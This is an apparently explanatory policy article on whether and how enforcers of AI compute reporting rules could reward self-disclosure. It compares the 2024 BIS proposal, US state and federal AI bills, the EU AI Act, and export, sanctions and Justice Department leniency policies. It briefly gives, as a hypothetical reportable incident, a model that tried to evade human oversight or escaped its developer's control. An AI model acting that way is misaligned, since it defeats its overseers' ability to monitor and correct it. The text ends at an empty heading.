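# Self-disclosure credit and compliance-program incentives in the enforcement of AI compute reporting

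## What is a compute reporting rule, and what does it mean to give credit for self-disclosure?

A compute reporting rule is a legal duty to tell the government about AI training runs or computing clusters above a set size. When a company breaches this duty, by accident or on purpose, the enforcing authority must decide how severely to punish it. In several older fields of US law, including export controls, economic sanctions and corporate crime, authorities reduce a company's penalty or decline to prosecute if it reports its own violation before they learn of it. This leniency is called self-disclosure credit. Whether it should apply to compute reporting is an open question. The case is somewhat unusual because the violation a company would disclose is usually itself a failure to report something to the government.

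### Training compute as a trigger

An AI model learns by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, in response to data, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares it to the distance a car has traveled. In this analogy, the car's speed is the number of operations the chips perform per second.

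The article gives several reasons why governments have chosen this number. Models trained with more compute generally perform better, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and someone else can check it afterward. Training at the frontier also costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. But the number is only a rough measure of danger. Research cited in the article found that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget about every nine months, so developers will eventually be able to reach a given capability with less compute than any fixed threshold. The article therefore recommends treating a threshold as a filter that prompts further scrutiny. A duty to report is a fairly light form of scrutiny.

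Two careful engineers could also report different totals for the same model, because there is no agreed standard for what to count. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long stage in which a model learns from broad data, and leave out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act counts all compute used to enhance a model before release, including compute used to generate synthetic data.

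### The rule BIS proposed in 2024

The clearest American example never took effect. On September 11, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, published a proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had directed Commerce to collect the information. BIS based its legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry for the national defense.

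A training run of more than 10^26 operations would have triggered the duty, as would acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large computing cluster. BIS defined such a cluster as machines networked at more than 300 gigabits per second with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. It would take longer in practice because clusters do not reach their theoretical maximum.

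A company engaged in either activity would have had to email BIS a notice every quarter, on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. Each notice had to include whatever the company planned for the following six months, so BIS would often have heard of a run before it began. BIS would then have sent questions about the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous or faulty behavior. The company would have had 30 days to answer these questions and seven days to answer any follow-ups. If a filing was incomplete, BIS would have told the company, which would have had 14 days to resubmit. A company that had filed once and had nothing further to report would still have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. The law firm WSGR expected the first questions to resemble a mandatory survey that BIS had sent to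 selected companies in January 2024.

BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms. Although BIS expected to update the thresholds, that number was likely to rise because the compute used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, or 16- to 25-fold over two years.

In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the information vital for ensuring that these systems are safe and reliable, can withstand cyberattacks, and carry limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries. The companies were already sharing some of it voluntarily. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, pointed out that a company under a voluntary commitment chooses what to share and when, whereas BIS could have enforced the rule, potentially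 with civil and criminal penalties. None of the leading developers that commented objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for two reports a year instead of four, and for more time to answer questions. But the proposed text did not itself include a scale of penalties or mention leniency for companies that reported their own violations.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Three days later he signed a second order, which required officials to review all agency actions taken under the old one and to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of American AI dominance (Federal Register, 2025). Lawyers were unsure at the time which projects would stop (National Law Review, *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*, 2025).

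The reporting rule seems to have lapsed without being finalized or formally withdrawn, though the records are thin. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not finalized, but relies on a copy from November 2024. A summary of Commerce's 2025 agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg does not include it among the planned, completed or withdrawn rules, but the summary covers only rules that affect trade.

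The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still regulates compute, but through export controls. Its November interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts chip exports to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The rule includes some reporting conditions, but they apply to chip exports, not training runs.

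### Five kinds of reporting failure

A covered training run is one large enough to trigger the duty to report. A reporting failure is a required report that is missing, late, incomplete, mistaken or knowingly false. The examples below use the 2024 proposal as if it were in force.

| Kind of failure | Example | What BIS would notice unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Honest miscount | A developer counts 6 × 10^25 operations and files nothing, when the correct count is 1.2 × 10^26. | Nothing |
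| Late report | In March a company schedules a covered training run for August, but it tells BIS in July instead of by April 15. | The July notice, but not when the company made its plans |
| Incomplete report | A company answers BIS's questions but omits one round of red-team results. | A blank answer, but not a test it has never heard of |
| Run deliberately left out | A company reports two covered training runs and hides a third to keep it from competitors. | Nothing |
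| False figure | A company reports a cluster's maximum as 1.5 × 10^20 operations per second when its engineers have calculated 4 × 10^20. | A plausible number |

The miscount in the table is easy to make. Much of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding a third, which a chip can do in one step. BIS specified that this step counts as two operations, so a developer who counts it as one will be off by a factor of two. Developers can also get the scope wrong, because BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning, while common practice is to count only pre-training.

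Credit is easiest to justify for a miscount. The violation was unintentional, the company may well find the mistake itself months later, and BIS would probably never learn of it otherwise. But the 2024 text had a procedure only for incomplete filings that BIS had spotted. A company that discovered its own wrong number had no procedure to use beyond the next quarterly report, where it could list updates and changes.

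Lateness and gaps are milder problems, at least for a company that has already filed once. Such a company has to confirm each quarter that it has nothing new to report, so a missing email is easy to notice. If a company has never filed, BIS cannot tell whether it has anything to report.

An authority gains the most from a confession when a company has hidden a training run or reported a false figure. It also has the least reason to be lenient in these cases, because the company broke the rule deliberately and can choose when to confess.

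It can be hard to tell a mistake from a choice. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes one such export case. Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, moved some assembly and testing to South Korea to keep a customer that had come under US restrictions. Its compliance staff then applied the wrong legal test, which was also the convenient one, and treated the equipment as foreign-made. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million, the statutory maximum. An authority would have the same difficulty judging whether a miscount that left a training run just below 10^26 was a mistake or a choice.

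### Three kinds of credit

A voluntary self-disclosure is a company's report of its own violation that meets the authority's conditions and reaches the authority before it learns of the violation another way. Self-disclosure credit is the lower penalty or decision not to prosecute that the company receives in return.

Compliance-program credit is a reduction for effective internal controls, whether the company had them at the time of the violation or built them afterward. For compute reporting, those controls might include an automatic log of the operations in every run and a named employee who checks the totals before each quarterly deadline. Cooperation credit is a reduction for helping an investigation, for example by handing over records or making engineers available for interviews. A company can earn it even when the authority found the violation first.

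The three often appear in the same case. In June 2026, BIS imposed a civil penalty of about $36 million on the German manufacturer Bosch over sensors and software that went to Huawei without the required US licenses. The Justice Department declined to pursue criminal charges, citing the company's voluntary self-disclosure, cooperation and timely remediation, which shows that a company can avoid prosecution and still face a large civil penalty. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS found that Bosch's export compliance team had lacked the expertise and resources to deal with a new rule.

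Authorities usually work out a civil penalty from a base penalty, a starting amount which they then adjust up or down. BIS, the sanctions office and the Justice Department each have their own rules for this, and the percentages here are invented. Suppose the base penalty for an unreported run is $10 million. The authority takes off half for self-disclosure, then a fifth of the remainder for cooperation, then a quarter of what is left for a sound compliance program:

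$10 million × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = $3 million

If the authority instead subtracted all three percentages from the base, the cuts would total 95 percent and the company would pay $500,000. A schedule of credits therefore has to specify how the credits combine as well as how large they are.

### Candor and price

The argument for credit starts from the fact that an authority can see little of frontier AI development, which happens mostly inside private companies. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the companies' own reports may not always be reliable, because the incentives to obscure results are growing. They also note that neither Order 14110 nor the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, included practical ways to catch violations, such as random inspections.

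Their remedy is to enlist the firms that supply computing power. A cloud provider could probably use billing records and basic hardware data to work out how much compute a customer has used and whether the customer was training a large model. Such checks would raise the detection probability, meaning the chance that the authority would find a violation if the company stayed silent. They would work less well where the developer runs its own data centers or has an exclusive partnership with the provider, as several leading developers do.

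BIS already requires US companies to report quarterly any requests they receive to join certain foreign boycotts. Between January 2025 and June 2026, it published four settlements under its anti-boycott rules, all of which involved voluntary self-disclosures. The sample is small, and the rules also forbid conduct other than failing to report, but the settlements suggest that an authority can come to depend heavily on companies that turn themselves in.

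The argument against credit is that a company can treat the discounted penalty as the price of secrecy. In the example above, a company that wants to keep a run secret for six months knows in advance that it can come forward afterward and pay $3 million, if nobody finds out first. That is modest next to the cost of the workloads Heim and colleagues have in mind, which they put at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The companies that BIS expected to cover, at most 15 rich firms filing every quarter, are also about as able as any to do this calculation. Having so few companies helps the authority too, because it could get to know each one and would remember which had confessed before.

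If an authority keeps its penalty discounts vague so that nobody can plan around them, a developer that has just found an honest miscount cannot rely on them either when its lawyers want to know what penalty to expect for disclosing it.

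## Do AI reporting laws and bills already reward companies that report their own violations?

Most AI reporting laws and bills do not explicitly reward companies for reporting their own violations. They set a maximum penalty and sometimes list factors for deciding the amount, but the two House bills with the most detailed penalty clauses provide no discount for coming forward. The clearest exception is the European Union's AI Act. Under Article 99, national authorities are to consider whether a company notified them of its own infringement. However, developers of general-purpose models, who carry out the largest training runs, face fines under Article 101, which does not include this instruction.

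AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report, compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Congress has not yet passed a comparable law.

Two U.S. House bills from the summer of 2026 specify their penalties. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), from Representative Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous behavior and capabilities in their models. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would combine incident reports with published safety frameworks, audits and registration.

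### What a company has to report, and when the clock starts

Some duties in these texts concern a model or a training run, and others concern an incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model escaping its developer's control.

The EU's AI Act is the closest law in force to what BIS proposed in 2024. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the BIS figure. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will.

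SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use compute mainly to decide which companies they cover. Both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and under both, a company above it must publish a report on each new model by the time it deploys the model. The FRONTIER Act would also bar a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model unless it had registered with the Commerce Department. (A large developer is one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million in revenue over three years.) But the registration statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not compute. A registered company could begin another huge training run without notifying the department, although it would have to provide regular summaries of the risks once it used the model internally.

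Incident reports have short deadlines. California allows 15 days and New York will allow 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act also sets a 72-hour deadline, and gives a developer 24 hours to alert law enforcement if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Moran's bill allows seven days.

In both House bills, the deadline for reporting an incident starts when the company knows of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. The FRONTIER Act's registration deadline doesn't depend on what the company knows. Once the Act had been law for a year, a developer would have to register within 90 days of first meeting the definition, even if no one there had noticed. A developer that undercounts its operations could therefore be in violation for months without knowing it. This suggests that self-disclosure credit could help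 more honest violators under a compute reporting rule than under an incident rule.

### Maximum penalties

SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), so an auditor there may find a lapse before the company has decided whether to report it.

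The FRONTIER Act sets the same maximum penalty as California, $1 million per violation, but counts each day of a continuing violation separately. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act also counts each day, with a maximum of $2 million. If an incident report arrived 90 days late, the maximum penalty would be $90 million under the FRONTIER Act and $180 million under Moran's bill. In California it would stay at $1 million if the attorney general treated the lapse as a single violation.

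Daily counting gives a company a reason to confess sooner, because each further day of silence adds to the possible fine. But the days that have already passed still count. A company that discovered and reported a year-old lapse would be admitting to a violation with a maximum fine of $365 million under the FRONTIER Act, before any credit an enforcer might choose to give. The possible fine is therefore largest for old, well-hidden violations, which an authority is also least likely to find without help.

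The penalty for failing to register is much smaller. The FRONTIER Act sets a penalty of $10,000 a day for a large developer that operates without a current registration, files false information in its registration or pays its fee late. A full year of penalties would total $3.65 million, less than half a percent of the $1 billion in spending that qualifies a developer as large. A prosecutor might argue that the general $1 million clause also applies, since it covers any violation of the same section of the bill, but courts usually apply the more specific provision.

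An older U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938 (2025), would create a federal testing program for advanced AI systems and set a minimum penalty of $1 million a day. An enforcer could drop a case or allege fewer days of violation, but could not reduce the daily penalty below $1 million for a company that reported its own violation.

The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for failing to notify the Commission of a model.

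### Factors that set the amount

The general penalty clauses of the FRONTIER Act list no factors for setting a penalty below the maximum. They don't reduce penalties for self-reporting or give companies a grace period to correct a late filing without penalty. The registration clause allows even less discretion, because it fixes the penalty at $10,000 a day.

SB 53 makes the size of the penalty depend on the severity of the violation. Severity more naturally refers to what went wrong and how much it mattered than to whether the company reported it. A company that discloses a hidden training run after several months has still hidden it for those months. California's attorney general could perhaps treat a lapse as less severe because the company reported it.

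Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce secretary would have to consider more factors when setting a penalty: the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, the company's culpability and record, any good-faith effort to comply, and "any other mitigating factor." A company that reported its own violation could argue that its disclosure counted as either of the last two. But the bill doesn't assign weights to the factors, so the company's lawyers could not predict how much disclosure would reduce the penalty.

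Article 99 of the EU's AI Act has the most developed list. It governs fines for breaking the Act's rules on AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and national authorities impose most of these fines. The list includes rough counterparts to all three kinds of credit. The authority should consider how far the company cooperated in fixing the infringement, how responsible the company was given the technical and organizational measures it had in place, and how the infringement came to light, in particular whether and to what extent the company reported it. Like Moran's bill, the article gives no percentages.

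Article 101, under which the Commission fines developers of general-purpose models, is much shorter. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the fine is proportionate and appropriate. It must also take into account any commitments the developer has made to address the Commission's concerns about a model, or has made under a code of practice, a voluntary document that describes how developers can comply with the Act. The article does not specify whether these commitments should raise or lower the fine. Presumably they would lower it for a developer that signed the code and followed it, but they might raise it for one that signed and then hid a training run.

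Article 101 mentions neither self-notification nor cooperation. A firm that sells a defective hiring tool can cite a clause in Article 99 that favors self-reporting, but a frontier developer that failed to report a training run has no equivalent. The developer does have one advantage, which is that the Commission can fine it only for an intentional or negligent infringement, so a careful company that made an honest miscount may owe nothing. Under the Act's timetable as adopted in 2024, Article 99 has applied since August 2, 2025, and Article 101 since August 2, 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

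### Protections short of a discount

Moran's bill rewards companies that report by limiting how the government and others can use the report, rather than by lowering fines. Nobody could use the report, or material the company created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the company in a civil, criminal or administrative case. For example, if a developer reported that its model had tried to evade human oversight, a plaintiff or prosecutor could not use that report against the developer. Federal, state and local governments also could not use the information to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action against it, though they could still act on evidence they found independently.

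This protection covers the admission that something went wrong with a model, but not a failure to report it on time. The bill lets the government use a report to check whether the company met its reporting obligations and to penalize it if it did not. Each report must give the date, or the approximate period, when the company discovered the problem. A company that reports an incident 40 days after discovering it is therefore 33 days late, has supplied the proof in its own report, and faces a penalty of up to $66 million.

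Some provisions help companies that file imperfect reports, though they do little for companies that file nothing. The bill requires only the details that the company knows at the time, and it requires the Commerce Department to accept supplements as more facts emerge. The FRONTIER Act also provides a way to amend incident reports. It prohibits false statements in a developer's published model reports only if the developer made them knowingly, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

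The FRONTIER Act does contain an opportunity to cure, but it covers danger from a model, not a missed filing. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Commerce secretary could order a developer to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing a provisional order, the secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too pressing. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation would be a crime.

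### The December proposals

Newer bills may supersede these clauses. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three that were before Congress in early December: the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison focuses on these powers and gives no penalty amounts. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) announced civil penalties under the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, but also gave no amounts.

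Even so, the design of these bills would affect how much a company gains by disclosing a violation. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so a company might have very little time to disclose a violation before the authority found it and the disclosure no longer counted as voluntary. The draft would also let the government's AI testing center, CAISI, require companies to set and keep to limits on the inputs to frontier development, such as compute. If CAISI imposed a compute limit, a company that had miscounted its compute might have to disclose that it had exceeded the limit as well as filed a wrong number, and an authority would probably be less forgiving of exceeding the limit. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

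The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. A regulator with that power could reward candor outside the law's penalty provisions, for example by examining a company's next application less closely if it has a record of honest reporting. For a developer racing to release a model, a few weeks' delay may matter more than a fine of a few million dollars.

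The new bills also change how many authorities a company has to satisfy. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden for three years any state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new incident-reporting and transparency duties on frontier developers. Hashim and colleagues point out that none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. A company that reported a lapse to the federal government and received a large penalty reduction could therefore still owe California a penalty for the same lapse.

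### What enforcers can do without a written credit

An enforcer can be lenient even where the law does not mention leniency. Who has that discretion varies a good deal:

| Law or bill | Maximum civil penalty | Factors named in the penalty clause | Who could reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Severity | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Higher ceiling for later violations | State attorney general |
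| FRONTIER Act, July text | $1 million per violation per day | None | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |
| FRONTIER Act, registration | $10,000 a day, fixed | None | The same officials, mainly by not suing |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | $2 million per violation per day | Culpability, record, good-faith effort, any other mitigating factor | Commerce secretary |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Up to 7 percent of turnover or €35 million, depending on the breach | Self-notification, cooperation, internal measures and others | Mostly national authorities |
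| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | Gravity, duration, proportionality, commitments | European Commission |

A self-disclosure credit would be easiest to add later under Moran's bill. The Commerce secretary would assess the penalty and could issue guidance on enforcement, so the department could publish a schedule of discounts and apply it without further action by Congress.

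The Commission could probably do something similar for unreported models, because Article 101 of the AI Act is worded broadly enough to allow it. EU competition law requires the Commission to consider the gravity and duration of an infringement when it fines a cartel, and does not mention self-reporting. The Commission still built a leniency program on that basis, under which the first member to report a cartel can avoid the fine entirely.

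Under the FRONTIER Act, a reliable promise of leniency would be harder to make. The new under secretary for AI security would receive the reports, but the US attorney general would sue over violations, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive incident reports. A company that filed an incident report late would therefore reveal its violation to those states as well as to the under secretary. The bill blocks a state's suit only while a federal suit over the same violation is pending. If the Justice Department declined to sue as a reward for self-reporting, every participating state could still bring its own case.

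## How do BIS, OFAC and the Justice Department reward self-disclosure?

BIS halves the maximum base penalty when a company voluntarily discloses an export violation. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces economic sanctions, offers a similar cut. The Justice Department will decline to prosecute a company that discloses a crime, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The three authorities have separate policies, so a disclosure that earns credit from one may earn none from another.

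Congress gave BIS a firmer basis for leniency than most AI laws and bills would give their enforcers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce secretary set penalty standards that reflect a violator's "record of cooperation with the Government in disclosing the violation."

### Four possible base penalties

Officials at BIS and OFAC start a penalty calculation with two questions: did the company voluntarily disclose the violation, and was the case egregious? Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), the director of the agency's Office of Export Enforcement decides whether a case is egregious. The director looks mainly at whether the company acted willfully or recklessly, how much its managers knew, and how badly the violation harmed national security or foreign policy. The two answers lead to one of four base penalties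 for each violation:

| Type of case | BIS (export controls) | OFAC (sanctions) |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed, not egregious | Up to half the transaction value | Half the transaction value, but no more than $188,850 |
| Not disclosed, not egregious | Up to the full transaction value | An amount from a schedule based on transaction value, but no more than $377,700 |
| Disclosed, egregious | Up to half the statutory maximum | Half the statutory maximum |
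| Not disclosed, egregious | Up to the statutory maximum | The statutory maximum |

The statutory maximum penalty is the greater of a fixed dollar amount or twice the value of the transaction. The fixed amount is $374,474 under ECRA, according to *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It is $377,700 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most sanctions programs. OFAC's limit for an ordinary disclosed case is half of the $377,700, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Raises Sanctions Fines to Keep Up with Inflation*.

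These amounts date from 2025. Agencies normally raise them every year, but a government shutdown kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 price data that the formula requires. The White House budget director told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

For an unlicensed shipment worth $2 million, the base penalty at BIS can reach $1 million if the company disclosed the violation and the case is not egregious, $2 million if only one of those conditions is met, and $4 million if neither is. For a large shipment, avoiding the egregious label therefore lowers the maximum base penalty as much as disclosing does.

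OFAC's base penalty depends much more on whether the agency classifies a violation as egregious than on whether the company disclosed it. For disclosed sanctions violations of the same size, the base penalty is $188,850 in an ordinary case and $2 million in an egregious one. Disclosure only halves the amount within each class. A company that expects OFAC to call its conduct egregious may still gain a lot by disclosing it, but its lawyers will probably put more effort into arguing that the conduct was not egregious.

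Both matrices would need changes to work for compute reporting, because a company that fails to report a training run has not sold anything. When BIS cannot determine a transaction value, it may use the economic benefit to the company instead. But the benefit of not reporting a run is hard to estimate, and an honest miscount may bring no benefit, which would make the base penalty zero. In an egregious case, the maximum might be only the fixed $374,474, a trivial sum for a frontier developer.

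Other US penalties for withholding information are smaller still. The Commerce Department's penalties include $1,740 a day, up to $17,412, for late export statistics, and between $5,911 and $59,114 for failing to supply data on international investment. An authority enforcing compute reporting could copy the practice of halving the penalty for a disclosed violation, but it would need a different starting amount.

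### What BIS changed in 2024

Until September 2024, BIS capped the base penalty for an ordinary violation at $125,000 if the company disclosed it and $250,000 if it did not, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Final Rule on Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024). A company that disclosed an unlicensed $100 million sale would have faced a base penalty of $125,000, or 0.125% of the sale. BIS thought the caps were too low to deter violations or persuade companies to invest in compliance, so it removed them. The base penalty for the same sale can now reach $50 million.

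The discount is still one half, but it now applies to a much larger penalty. In this example, disclosure can now save a company $50 million, up from $125,000, if BIS would otherwise have found the sale. If BIS would never have found it, disclosure can cost the company the same amount. Raising penalties therefore makes disclosure more attractive to a company that expects to be caught and less attractive to one that doesn't.

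BIS also deleted the percentages it had attached to some mitigating factors, such as a reduction of up to 25 percent for a first violation. Companies had come to treat these reductions as entitlements, even though aggravating factors could offset them. Officials now weigh all the factors together and may set the final penalty above or below the base amount. Under the guidelines, a company has no right to a settlement or to any particular terms. Lawyers can still look up the ceiling for each type of case, but they can only estimate the final penalty.

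#### The fast track for minor violations

A company can disclose a minor or technical violation by emailing BIS a short description, and BIS will generally reply within 60 days that it plans no action or is issuing a warning letter. The company can also combine all the minor violations from the previous quarter in one submission, as a list or spreadsheet. Immaterial errors in electronic export filings qualify for this treatment, as do records lost to a flood or a computer virus. Violations with aggravating factors do not qualify, and BIS can demand a full account if it suspects any such factors.

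This part of the BIS system would transfer most easily to compute reporting. A developer that filed a notice two days late, or left one test out of its answers, could send a correction with its next quarterly notice and expect a warning letter at worst. An honest miscount that kept a whole training run out of the reports would be a harder case, because the authority would be missing information it needs.

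For a significant violation, the company should notify BIS as soon as possible after discovering it and then has 180 days to submit a full account, with supporting documents and a signed certification that the account is true. BIS recommends that the company review the previous five years of its exports. If the company meets the deadline, BIS treats everything in the full account as disclosed on the day of the first notice, including violations the company found during the review. This lets a company come forward before it knows how large the problem is. If it misses the deadline, it may lose some or all of the credit.

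#### A penalty for staying silent

BIS now counts a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor, which can raise the penalty or lead to charges where BIS might once have sent a warning letter. Previously, a company that found a serious violation and kept quiet only gave up the discount for disclosing it. BIS also deleted a note assuring companies that failing to disclose did not amount to concealment. These changes strengthen the incentive to disclose without increasing the discount.

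To apply this factor, BIS has to show that the company had found the violation, and the best evidence will often be in the company's own compliance files. For an AI developer, that might be an internal spreadsheet showing a training run above the threshold, dated months before the company told anyone. A company that never checked its totals would have no such spreadsheet. BIS can also hold a weak compliance program against a company, but the new factor still gives one that intends to stay silent a reason not to look hard for violations.

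The 2024 rule also rewards companies for reporting others. If a company's tip leads to an enforcement action against someone else, BIS can count the tip as exceptional cooperation in a later case against that company, even one about unrelated conduct. Gibson Dunn calls this unusual among self-disclosure programs. This credit might be useful in frontier AI, where the few companies under a compute reporting rule would hire each other's engineers and watch each other's data centers closely, but it might also encourage rivals to accuse each other.

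### What disqualifies a disclosure at OFAC

The Office of Foreign Assets Control's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009) explain the 50 percent penalty cut as a way to learn of violations the office would not otherwise have heard about. OFAC therefore gives no self-disclosure credit when someone else is legally required to report the same violation and does so.

When a bank blocks a company's payment because the recipient is under sanctions, the bank must report the blocked payment to OFAC. If it does so before OFAC decides the case, the company loses its self-disclosure credit, even if the company disclosed first.

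Banks, exporters and securities firms each complained that this exclusion was unfair to their industry in particular. Several commenters wanted OFAC to consider whether the company had acted in good faith. OFAC replied that its officials could not reliably tell good faith from bad, and that a clear rule was easier to administer.

Suppose compute reporting copied this rule, and the law also required cloud providers to report their customers' largest workloads. A developer that rented its chips would lose self-disclosure credit whenever its provider filed a report, while a developer with its own data centers would remain eligible. The credit would then go mainly to the companies that are hardest to observe. That makes sense if the aim is to uncover hidden violations, but it would seem unfair to a developer that had made an honest mistake on rented hardware.

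OFAC may also deny credit if a disclosure contains false or misleading information, or if it is still materially incomplete after the company has had a reasonable time to supplement it. Senior management must approve the disclosure. If an employee reports a violation without that approval, OFAC treats the employee as a third party and gives the company no credit for the report. Since February 2026, companies have been able to submit disclosures through an online portal.

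A company that does not qualify for self-disclosure credit can still earn credit for cooperating. OFAC generally cuts the base penalty by 25 to 40 percent for substantial cooperation. On a base penalty of $10 million, a company that disclosed would start at $5 million, while one that cooperated only after OFAC found the violation would owe $6 million to $7.5 million. Disclosing can therefore save as little as a tenth of the original amount, although OFAC may reduce the penalty further if the company also cooperates.

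### The Justice Department's three tracks

BIS and OFAC impose civil penalties, which don't require proof that a company meant to break the law. The Justice Department handles criminal cases, and an export or sanctions violation is generally a crime only if it was willful. On March 10, 2026, the department announced its first department-wide self-disclosure policy for corporate criminal cases, except antitrust cases. It replaced the separate policies of individual divisions and US attorneys' offices.

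The new policy keeps most of the Justice Department's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, as revised in May 2025. A comparison by the law firm Paul, Weiss describes three tracks.

#### Declination

Under the first track, the department will decline to prosecute a company that meets four conditions:

1. It voluntarily disclosed the misconduct to the department.
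2. It fully cooperated with the investigation.
3. It fixed the problem in a timely and appropriate way.
4. There are no aggravating circumstances.

Under the Justice Department's 2025 text, a company must disclose misconduct before the department knows of it and before there is an imminent threat that the department will find out. The company must also disclose reasonably soon after learning of the problem, and it must not have had a preexisting obligation to disclose it to the department. That last condition could be a serious obstacle for a company that has broken a reporting rule. To cooperate fully, the company has to hand over all relevant facts that are not legally privileged, including facts about every individual involved. Fixing the problem includes analyzing its causes, disciplining the people responsible and building an effective compliance program.

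Aggravating circumstances include especially serious or widespread misconduct, severe harm and a criminal record. Under the 2025 policy, a criminal case against the company counted only if it was both from the past five years and based on similar misconduct. Under the 2026 policy, either condition is enough. Prosecutors can still decline to prosecute when there are aggravating circumstances, but the company can't rely on it.

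Under the 2025 text, a company that received a declination still had to give up its profits from the misconduct and compensate any victims, and the Justice Department would publish the decision.

#### The near miss

The second track is for a company that cooperated and fixed the problem but missed one of the other conditions, for example because it reported in good faith but too late to qualify, or because aggravating circumstances warranted a criminal resolution. Unless those circumstances are particularly egregious or numerous, the department will offer a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors promise not to bring charges if the company keeps to certain terms. The agreement will last less than three years, and the company will not have to pay for an independent compliance monitor.

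The company also gets a reduction of 50 to 75 percent from the low end of the fine range in the federal sentencing guidelines. The 2025 version fixed the reduction at 75 percent. If the range is $40 million to $80 million, a near-miss company would have paid $10 million under the 2025 version and would now pay between $10 million and $20 million. Paul, Weiss expects the amount to depend on how well the company cooperated and fixed the problem. This gives the company a reason to keep doing both after it discloses, but it also makes the fine harder to predict when the company is deciding whether to come forward.

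#### Discretion

All other cases fall under the third track, where prosecutors decide the form of the resolution. The 2025 policy limited the reduction on this track to 50 percent, so in the same example a company that never reported but cooperated very well could have paid as little as $20 million. If that limit still applies, the lowest fine for a company that stayed silent now equals the highest fine for a near miss, though the near-miss company would still get the shorter agreement and avoid a monitor.

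#### Whistleblowers and regulators

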